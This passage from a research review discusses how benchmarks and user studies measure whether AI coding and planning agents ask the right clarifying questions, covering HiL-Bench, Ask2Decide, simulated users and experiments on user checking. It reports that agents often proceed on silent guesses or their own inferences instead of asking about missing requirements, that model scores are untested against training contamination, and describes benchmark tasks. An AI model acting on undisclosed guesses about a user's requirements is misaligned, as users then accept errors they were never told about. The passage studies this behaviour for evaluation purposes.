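Pass rates magnify differences in how well agents ask questions, because one unresolved blocker fails the whole task. Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent has the same independent chance of resolving each one. At 60%, it resolves all four in 13% of attempts and has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. At 90%, those figures are 66% and 96%. A model can therefore rise a long way in the ranking by getting moderately better at noticing gaps.

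Newer models score much higher, so the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date. The latest version of the paper already reports that GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. On the current leaderboard from Elfeki and colleagues, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 79.7% of all 300 tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 77.3%, Grok 4.7 passes 76.0%, GPT-6 Astra passes 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 59.0%.

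It's unclear how much of this rise comes from better judgement. The leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35.3%, while the paper reports 24% and 20% for the same models on the same number of tasks. The scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex have barely changed, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the differences. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

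The ranking also counts only tasks passed. Muse Wonder's recall is probably high, because it must resolve most blockers to pass so many tasks, but the ranking doesn't show how many questions it asked. Newer versions don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 6 points below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 7 points below GPT-5.5, although the margins of error overlap for both pairs.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

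All of these scores come from models running in SWE-agent, a simple research harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. Most developers use a commercial harness such as Codex or Claude Code, and the same model can behave quite differently in those. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several harnesses in May 2026, first with the default settings and then with changes intended to make the agents ask more questions.

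With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both seldom used their built-in tools for asking questions. In some products, the default instructions discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. This is a serious obstacle in HiL-Bench, where many gaps in the information appear only during the work.

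Trinh and colleagues then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, repeated it in the system prompt and supplied a second tool for asking. Without further training, Codex rose to 53% and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code's best configuration reached only 15%.

The two agents responded to different instructions. Codex improved most when told that it must ask and would fail the task otherwise. With the same wording, Claude Code reached only 12%, because it kept relying on its own inferences. Claude Code did better when told that even an answer implied by the existing code wasn't good enough, but this made little difference to Codex.

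The jump from 7% to 53% shows that much of the under-asking came from how the product was set up rather than from a fixed limit of the model. But the instructions that produced it suit HiL-Bench unusually well. Every task in the benchmark has gaps that the code can't fill, so a rule against inferring anything from the code can't make the agent ask about a blocker it could have resolved alone. In a normal project, the same rule would make the agent ask what a parser should return even when every other parser in the project returns null.

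### Scoring a fact by what it changes

HiL-Bench treats every blocker as equally important because any unresolved blocker fails the task, but in ordinary work some gaps matter much more than others. *From Questions to Decisions* introduces Ask2Decide, a November 2026 benchmark that measures how much each missing fact matters. Its 43 tasks involve planning problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts or routing vehicles. These can be written mathematically, so a program called a solver can find the best plan and calculate how a missing fact would change it.

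The agent receives a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. A simulated operator knows what has changed today, such as a truck breaking down, and sends up to 15 messages. The operator answers only specific questions, so the agent can't get this information by asking whether there are other constraints. The agent then submits a plan. If the operator rejects it, the agent can revise it up to twice, but the benchmark's main score uses the first plan.

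The loss of a plan is 0 if it is the best possible one and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The importance of a fact is its regret, meaning the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the agent never learns whether the fact is true:

Regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

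Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but a road on it may be closed, and the best route that avoids the road is 120 km. The short route has a loss of 1 if the road is closed. The long route works either way and is at worst 20% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.2. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities, but this means a closure with a one-in-a-thousand chance gets the same regret as one that happens every week.

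A fact can have a large effect on the outcome and still have zero regret. In a task about blending candy, the best possible profit today is $2,800. An agent that knew everything except today's price of glucose syrup would expect $3,250, but it would choose the same blend, so asking about the price wouldn't improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

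The regret of not having a fact also depends on which other facts the agent has. In a task about booking rides, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, although the records list 11:40. The regret of not having this fact is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that has all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret is zero with only the records and 0.141 with all the other hidden facts. An agent that values questions one at a time, like the systems of Dong and colleagues, would at first assign no value to asking about the limit.

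Many of the relevant facts have a twin, which is a fact of the same form about something else that doesn't change the best plan. In the ride task, the twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate, while one that works out which facts could affect its plan should learn more of the relevant facts than the twins.

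Four models attempted the tasks. When they had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its average loss still rose from 0.03 to 0.60. The models could solve most of the planning problems when given the facts, but they often failed to find out the facts they needed.

Three of the models learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting their first plan. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions and learned 3% of the relevant facts and 0% of the twins. For the other three, the confidence intervals for relevant facts and twins overlap, so even this small difference is uncertain. The difference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task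 and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

The twins may make the agents look less discerning than they are, because even an ideal agent would ask about some of them. Vehicle 2's return time didn't matter, but an agent that hasn't asked doesn't know whether the answer will be 10:40 or 9:30, and an earlier time might have changed the plan. The value-of-information rule averages over the answers the agent might hear, whereas the regret labels generally compare the records with the one fact the task's designers wrote.

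Scoring the first plan makes a large difference. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections and revisions, while asking fewer than one question per task. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. Scoring only the final plan would have hidden most of the difference in how well those three asked questions.

### What each score leaves out

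Regret can distinguish a fact that would ruin the plan from one that would barely affect it, while Ask-F1 gives each one point. But calculating regret requires a complete mathematical description of the task and a way to compare every possible plan. No solver can calculate how much harm an empty string in the parser will do, because that depends on what the rest of the program does with it and on who relies on the data. HiL-Bench can include such a task because its annotators only have to know the right answer, not the consequences of a wrong one.

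Neither score measures the user's effort. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions equally, whether they take five seconds to answer or ten minutes. Ask2Decide reports how many questions the agent asked but doesn't deduct points for them, so an agent that used all 15 messages and found the best plan would get a perfect score.

*ClarEval* comes closer to measuring delay by averaging the turn numbers at which the agent resolves each missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.4. But the average leaves out requirements that the agent never resolves, so an agent that resolves one of five requirements in its first turn and misses the rest gets the best possible score. The average is therefore meaningful only alongside recall, which *ClarEval* also reports.

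Scale Labs uses a simpler measure in another benchmark, LHAW. It compares success on complete tasks with success on versions that have information removed, both with and without a simulated user the agent can ask. Comparing results with and without the user shows how much the conversation helped overall, but not which questions helped.

### Whether unguessable tasks exaggerate under-asking

HiL-Bench excludes anything an agent could guess, so it doesn't test cases where guessing is sensible. An agent that has learned from ordinary requests to rely on its guesses will do badly when every task depends on several things it can't guess.

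A developer therefore can't use the pass rates to estimate how often an agent will fail in ordinary work because it didn't ask. That depends on how many requests are missing information that matters, and how often the agent would guess it correctly. Every HiL-Bench task is missing such information, and a guess would almost never be right. Because no task is complete, the benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent would bother a user who had already provided everything.

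In a check of *ClarEval*, two experts rated the naturalness of 50 of its altered requests at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But even if each request is realistic, requests with missing information can still be much more common in the benchmark than in practice.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more mixed test, in which only 58.5% of the 130 tasks require a question. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and receives a history of 3,051 past actions by the phone's fictional owner. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the history, so asking about it counts as unnecessary. The agent does have to ask for the time and the number of guests, because they aren't in the history.

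Agents still asked too little, so under-asking is not just a result of filling every task with blockers. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 11%. Claude completed 92% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got only 48% of tasks entirely right.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from their tests that agents can ask good questions but are poor at judging when to ask. The results from Ning and colleagues fit this fairly well. Depending on the agent, 60% to 77% of requests obtained a new detail that only the user could supply, and the rest were repeated, irrelevant or answerable from the history. Missed questions were a bigger problem than poor ones. When Ning and colleagues added a separate step for clarification, the agents recovered more of the missing details and completed more tasks,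 but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

Guessing also worked more often than the test's designers intended. They tried to choose answers that differed from each app's default settings, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the defaults. Yet Kimi K3 asked for only 16% of the details it needed from the user and satisfied 39% of the criteria that depended on them. Ning and colleagues average the two figures differently, which may explain part of the difference, but the rest suggests that Kimi K3 guessed some details correctly without asking.

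## Having people use the agent and judge it

HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide can show whether an agent asked about the right fact. But software answers the questions in both tests, so the questions don't interrupt anyone and nobody has to decide whether to trust the result. Researchers need human participants to learn how questions affect people. They must choose between live use and recordings, and decide who judges, what they judge, and whether to collect opinions or observe behaviour.

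### Live sessions and recordings

Recordings are quicker to judge than live sessions because raters can skip ahead. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) tested whether the two give the same results. Its agents worked in a virtual playroom, where one player gives an instruction, such as to put a white robot on the bed, and the other carries it out. For the recordings, the researchers replayed instructions from earlier games between people, let the agent respond, and had raters mark each attempt as a success or a failure. For the live sessions, people instructed the agent in real time. The best agent succeeded in 57.0% of recorded attempts and 59.0% of live ones, and both methods ranked the agents in the same order.

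This is good evidence that recordings are enough for simple instructions, but it doesn't extend to clarifying questions. A recorded player can't answer the agent's questions, so the group left out tasks that needed a conversation. Outside raters also scored the live sessions afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the people giving the instructions would have agreed with those scores.

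Recordings can still show what an agent did about a gap in a request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents given incomplete queries, sorts responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness of the gap. The researchers and a language model each labelled about 192 responses, using the agent's recorded reasoning and final answer, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92). In the parser example, a reviewer could likewise tell whether the agent overlooked the missing fallback value or noticed it and chose null, but the recording wouldn't show whether the developer would have minded a question.

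Mohanty and colleagues describe 45 live sessions that the IGLU organisers used to compare building agents from their 2022 competition. In each session, a crowd worker tried the same building task with two anonymous agents and picked the better one. The strongest entry, Brain Agent, won 17 of its 30 comparisons. The organisers' baseline won 15 of 28, and another entry, MHB-Pegasus, won 13 of 32. MHB-Pegasus had beaten the baseline by 0.178 to 0.150 on the automatic score, which compares the finished blocks with the target. With so few comparisons, the reversal in the workers' ranking could easily be chance.

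The workers' comments were more informative than their votes. Workers reported that none of the agents completed the task, which they couldn't indicate when forced to choose between two agents. The sessions also didn't test clarification, which IGLU scored separately, without a live user.

### The user's view and the outsider's

Users and outside raters can disagree about the same conversation. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people talked to five coaching agents about everyday concerns such as sleep and fitness. Health experts and a language model then assessed the conversations, and their judgements often differed from the users'. The language model agreed reasonably well with users on objective matters but poorly on subjective ones.

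Users gave low rankings to the two agents that asked a lot of questions before recommending anything. Only 35% of users put one of these agents in their top two, and 3% put the other, compared with about 60% for each of the two agents that mixed questions with suggestions. One participant said the questioning made the conversation feel one-sided.

Outside raters also disagree with each other. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) measures how consistently people rate conversations they didn't take part in. For satisfaction, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and averaging several raters' scores raised it to 0.69. Averaging evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias the raters all share, such as one that comes from not having had to answer the questions themselves.

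Outside raters' agreement also depends on what they judge, and is higher for the relevance of a single reply than for the efficiency of a whole conversation. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was 0.61 for whether a reply was relevant, 0.50 for whether the system understood the user over the whole conversation, and 0.29 for whether the conversation was efficient.

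Judging each question separately can show that an agent is asking unneeded questions, which a single score for the whole session could hide. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents with simulated users, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

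An agent can ask a good question and still produce a bad result. If the developer answers "null" and the agent writes an empty string anyway, a rater who sees only the question will approve of it. Someone judging the finished parser will catch the mistake, but can't tell an informed choice from a lucky guess. A study therefore needs judgements of both the question and the parser from the same session.

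### Asking people what they thought

Users can also prefer an agent that asks questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it adapted to ask for more context. Participants preferred the adapted version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers and how efficiently it got them useful information.

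This seems to conflict with the coaching study, but the adapted assistant showed its best answer so far in a panel beside its questions. That gave users something useful while they were still answering, which they didn't get from agents that only asked questions. The preference therefore can't be attributed to the questions alone.

People who bring their own problems care about the answer, but researchers often don't know the right answer, so they can't tell from the ratings whether the advice was correct. When researchers assign the problems, they can check the answers, but participants have less reason to care about them.

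Users' behaviour can be as informative as their ratings. In the coaching study, users cut short 58% of conversations with one of the question-heavy agents and 71% with the other, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three agents. When an agent produces work, the most important behaviour to observe is often whether users check the work before accepting it.

### How questions changed what people checked

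In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues published an experiment that measured both opinions and checking. They had 180 people make everyday decisions with a chat assistant. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two multiple-choice questions first. Each participant completed three of six scenarios, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York.

Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the scenario left open. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The agent could ask about that preference, and the recommendation always followed the answer.

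Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which contained a planted error that broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might correctly recommend a lock for the user to install but give a two-week timeline. Participants could find each error by comparing the recommendation with the written requirements.

| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
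| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Feeling a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Erroneous recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Planted errors named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |

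All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The differences between participants' averages were small to moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations for review time, 0.42 for decision time and 0.38 for the share of recommendations accepted unchanged. Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

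Participants who answered questions accepted a recommendation more often when its error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Each of them was shown one such error and one in a part that no question had covered. With the lock, a question about who will install it is close to an error about the installation deadline, but not to one about a neighbour's access while cat-sitting. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error near a question's subject and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They named 23% of the nearby errors and 37% of the others.

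The 37% is almost the same as the 38% in the group that received no questions, so the questions seem to have made people less likely to catch errors close to what they had just discussed, with little effect on other errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled, as in the grounding process that Clark and Brennan described. Another explanation is that people look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received.

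Participants who answered questions accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct recommendations and 13 points more of the erroneous ones. They were mainly more willing to accept any recommendation, and weren't much worse at telling good ones from bad. Part of the increase was a benefit, because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. Participants requested changes because of their preferences in 11% of cases, down from 19%.

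People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. After the study, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of cases where they had only suspected something was wrong. A study that only asks people what they noticed will therefore overestimate how many errors they would have stopped.

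### What to measure together

A study that collected only satisfaction ratings would have counted these questions as an improvement, even though users accepted more erroneous recommendations. But the increase in accepted errors doesn't show that asking is harmful overall, because Zheng and colleagues gave both groups the same number of errors. In practice, questions are meant to prevent some of those errors.

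Their acceptance rates give a rough idea of how many errors asking has to prevent. Suppose an agent that doesn't ask gets 20 out of 100 recommendations wrong, and its users accept 39% of those, or about eight. If users accept 52% of the errors from an agent that asks, that agent can make at most 15 errors without users accepting more than eight. Asking would have to prevent a quarter of the errors to break even. The fraction will differ for other tasks and users, but a study can calculate it only if it records errors both before and after the user's review.

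A study of clarifying questions should therefore record several outcomes for each session:

- The errors in the agent's work before the user reviews it, and the errors that remain after the user accepts it. Some of the tasks should have planted errors, both near the subjects of the questions and away from them.
- The user's total time, including answering questions, checking the work and correcting it.
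- Whether each question was about something the agent needed to know, and whether the agent used the answer.
- The user's satisfaction and sense of effort.

Evaluations can easily undercount the time people spend using an agent. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reviewing each recommendation and deciding what to change. But this doesn't include the time they spent answering the questions, so they may not have saved any time overall.

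The experiment also has limits as a guide to interactive agents. The researchers wrote the requests and prepared the possible recommendations in advance, and the assistant never responded to requests for changes. It used no tools, although the screen displayed a simulated search. A developer who receives a parser can run it and inspect the changes, which might expose a wrong fallback value. But passing tests might make the developer less careful.

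The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, who might check more carefully before buying a car or signing a lease. The experiment also tested only errors that people could find by rereading the requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, but only one found a factual error that required checking a source. It's unclear whether questions would make factual errors even harder to catch.

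### Showing the agent's decisions instead of asking

An agent can also act without asking and then show the user which decisions it made. Showing these decisions would strengthen Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' case for acting first when corrections are easy, because users can correct a choice only if they know about it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state. The teacher sees that the price matches the one on the aquarium's website and buys the tickets. The teacher discovers the mistake only when the class arrives and has to pay a surcharge. If the agent had also shown the price for non-residents, the teacher could have caught the problem without answering any questions beforehand.

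The researchers, based mainly at the University of Washington, tested this idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. One task was to judge whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Reasonable analyses of the same data give results ranging from positive to negative, depending on choices such as which factors to control for. Each participant saw a single analysis for one dataset, and three or nine alternatives for another. The single analysis always had the highest or lowest result.

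The researchers measured how far people moved from their initial belief towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Seeing alternative analyses reduced this movement by 0.28, a standardised effect of 0.63, but added about 138 seconds of review time and made the task feel more complex. Showing nine analyses instead of three helped only a little more, so a short selection may be enough.

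People rarely came up with alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific change to the analysis. A full record of the agent's work is therefore unlikely to be enough for users to spot its hidden choices.

These results probably show the method at its best. The single analysis was deliberately extreme, and the alternatives came from a benchmark built by experts. A real agent would have to recognise its own choices before it could show them. If it didn't notice that the parser's fallback value was missing, it wouldn't list null as an assumption.

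*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto that uses another model to run a panel beside the main chat. While the agent works, the panel lists decisions the user didn't specify, and the user can ask about them there without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications with and without the panel.

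The median wait was similar in both conditions, at 72 seconds with the Sidecar panel and 76 without it. But participants spent 13% of the waiting time away from the agent's browser tab with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it, so Sidecar took up time they would otherwise have used for messages or other work. With Sidecar, their median rating for considering new alternatives rose from 4 to 6 out of 7, and their rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

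Six participants said the panel helped them find unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. However, ratings for noticing choices they hadn't asked for rose only from 5 to 6, which wasn't statistically significant. The panel also suggested new ideas and let people chat, so the study can't show how much the list of decisions contributed. One designer didn't want to review the algorithms the agent had chosen, because she had deliberately left those choices to it. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font.

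Showing people an agent's decisions can also make them more willing to rely on it. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), a study of long-running research agents, every participant said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it presented several options with reasons. This reliance may be justified, or it may be the kind of easy acceptance that Zheng and colleagues found after clarifying questions. Planting errors would help distinguish the two.

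Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues compared showing users an agent's decisions with asking about them first. A direct comparison would give the same incomplete requests to an agent that asks, an agent that guesses silently, and an agent that guesses and lists its assumptions. The 138 seconds spent reviewing alternatives is probably longer than it takes to answer one multiple-choice question. But a developer could in a few seconds check a note that the parser returns null on failure, and one list could cover many such choices.

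## Replacing people with simulated users

A study like the one by Zheng and colleagues needs new participants every time the developer changes the agent. Most tests of interactive agents, including HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide, avoid this by having a simulated user answer the agent's questions. In some studies, the simulated user also rates the agent afterwards, though a model that does one of these tasks well may do the other badly.

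### Building a simulated user

A simulated user is usually a general-purpose language model given written instructions. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea et al., 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents, builds these instructions from a profile of the user, a goal, and the background knowledge the user would have. In the parser example, the profile might describe an experienced developer who writes short messages, the goal would be a working parser, and the knowledge would include the fallback value. The agent sees only the opening request.

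The instructions also need rules about what the simulated user may reveal. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it precisely, and volunteers nothing else. It deflects other questions without hinting at what is missing. In the coding tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user has the full specification but may not paste it or write code. As in HiL-Bench, this stops an agent from getting every answer with one question.

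*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, allows one exception. If the agent states a wrong value and can still change the action, the simulated user may correct it. An agent that announces it will return an empty string could therefore learn the right value without asking. Human reviewers found no rule violations in 97 of 100 conversations. Other simulators have been much less reliable. *MultiVerse* cites an audit from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulator from its predecessor, τ-bench. Such an error can make an agent fail a task.

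A stopping rule ends the session. In *VISTA*, the simulated user can end it at any time, and there is a limit on turns. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also gave some simulated users limited patience. Their assistant asks about a picture the user wants and then writes a description for an image generator. An impatient user stops answering after *p* questions, and a random draw sets *p* so that

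Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b*/*B*)^1.5

where *B* is the most questions the assistant can ask. If *B* is four, the user stops after one question 12.5% of the time, after two 23% of the time and after three 30% of the time, and answers all four 35% of the time.

Researchers can also base a simulated user on a real one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract user profiles from recorded sessions. One profile described a non-technical gamer who writes terse problem reports and wants an app that works without any file editing. In another session, a user asked for accurate speech models that could run on an ordinary processor, and the agent proposed two. The profile wrongly listed those two as the user's requirements, so a new agent that chose different models could appear to ignore what the user wanted.

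### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers and has to make the right changes to a database. They recruited 451 people in the US to play the customers in place of a simulator, and three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

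Each simulator's overall score is the average of six measures of its resemblance to people, each scored from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which is a realistic ceiling for a simulator. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Measure | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Highest score of any simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
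| Information in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| The user's own uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The overall score gives the six measures equal weight, but they aren't equally important for studying clarifying questions. Communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, includes politeness and the use of dashes. The third measure covers how much the user hedges and what the user asks, but not how well the user answers the agent. The information in each message is more relevant, and on that measure the best simulator scored 9 points below people.

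More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a user. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 overall, 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave details only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full, polite sentences and finished in three. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When an agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could try.

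Zhou, Sun and colleagues say simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent they tested succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. An agent that is bad at asking questions or recovering from mistakes has fewer chances to fail when the customer provides details before the agent needs them and stays helpful after a mistake.

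The real gap may be larger, because the participants were also playing a role. The researchers kept only the sessions in which a language model judged that the participants had followed their instructions with reasonable effort, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't help overall. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of hedging messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

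Other researchers build difficult behaviour into the simulator. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) uses separate modules to add impatience and irrelevant remarks to a cooperative simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to show 13 behaviours common among real users, including not cooperating with clarifying questions.

### When the success rates are wrong

A simulated user can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated sessions had succeeded.

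The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, about 5 points below the 50% average across the levels of success with simulated users. The gap at individual levels was larger, averaging 15.1 points, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall average. With participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of sessions on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of the first difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but it doesn't explain the second as easily.

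The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a benchmark's developers switched simulators between versions, an unchanged agent could appear to improve by about 9 percentage points.

Simulated users also represented some groups worse than others. In the US, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the White speakers and 39.4% with the Black speakers.

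Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed sessions with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. They blamed the user for 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people, and attributed the higher figure for people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance. A good clarifying question could have prevented some of those failures, so tests with simulated users may leave out situations where asking is especially useful.

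### Having the simulator rate the questions

After each session, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the number of clarifying questions was too low, about right or too high, and whether answering them took low, medium or high effort. GPT-5.1 then completed the same survey about the same conversations.

GPT-5.1 generally rated the experience more highly than people did, but rated task completion slightly lower. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%. Its effort ratings call for particular caution because, like an outside rater, it hadn't had to answer the agent's questions.

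The benchmark's automatic check couldn't replace people's ratings either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the sessions that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the sessions that passed. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks, or from participants being unable to see whether the database was correct. But ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also almost the same whether a session passed or failed.

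### Calibrating a simulator with real replies

*From Questions to Decisions* had 19 people play the operator, who answers the agent's questions, in 79 sessions on 22 of its planning tasks. Participants could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan the agent submitted, so they didn't need to be experts in scheduling or routing. The paper compares the participants' 321 replies with those of a default simulator, a language model with one set of instructions. It also uses the participants' replies to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp.

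| | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People and the default simulator differed most after the agent submitted a wrong plan. People often said only that the plan was wrong or gave a hint. The simulator nearly always supplied the missing fact, so the agent could correct the plan without asking anything.

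Before that point, the agent did worse with the default simulator than with people. Its first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of sessions with the simulator and 32.9% with people, perhaps because people gave slightly more facts per reply. After revisions, the plan was still unworkable in 6.1% and 7.6% of sessions, respectively. A simulated user can therefore make the same agent look worse at planning from the answers it gets and slightly better at recovering from mistakes.

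CalOp produces each reply in three steps. First, ordinary code determines how to respond, for example whether to reject the plan without explanation and how many facts to give, based on how often people did each. A language model then selects the facts the agent asked about. Finally, a second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as style examples.

Averaged over 11 measures, CalOp's replies differed from people's about half as much as the default simulator's did. In a separate check, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked CalOp about every fact found the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks.

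However, more realistic replies don't guarantee more realistic results. On a slightly different set of 24 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the default simulator, so there's no sign that calibration brought first plans closer to the results with people. This comparison used one agent and one run per task. CalOp also reproduces the average habits of a small group, so it may not resemble the users of another product.

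### How simulation distorts the value of a question

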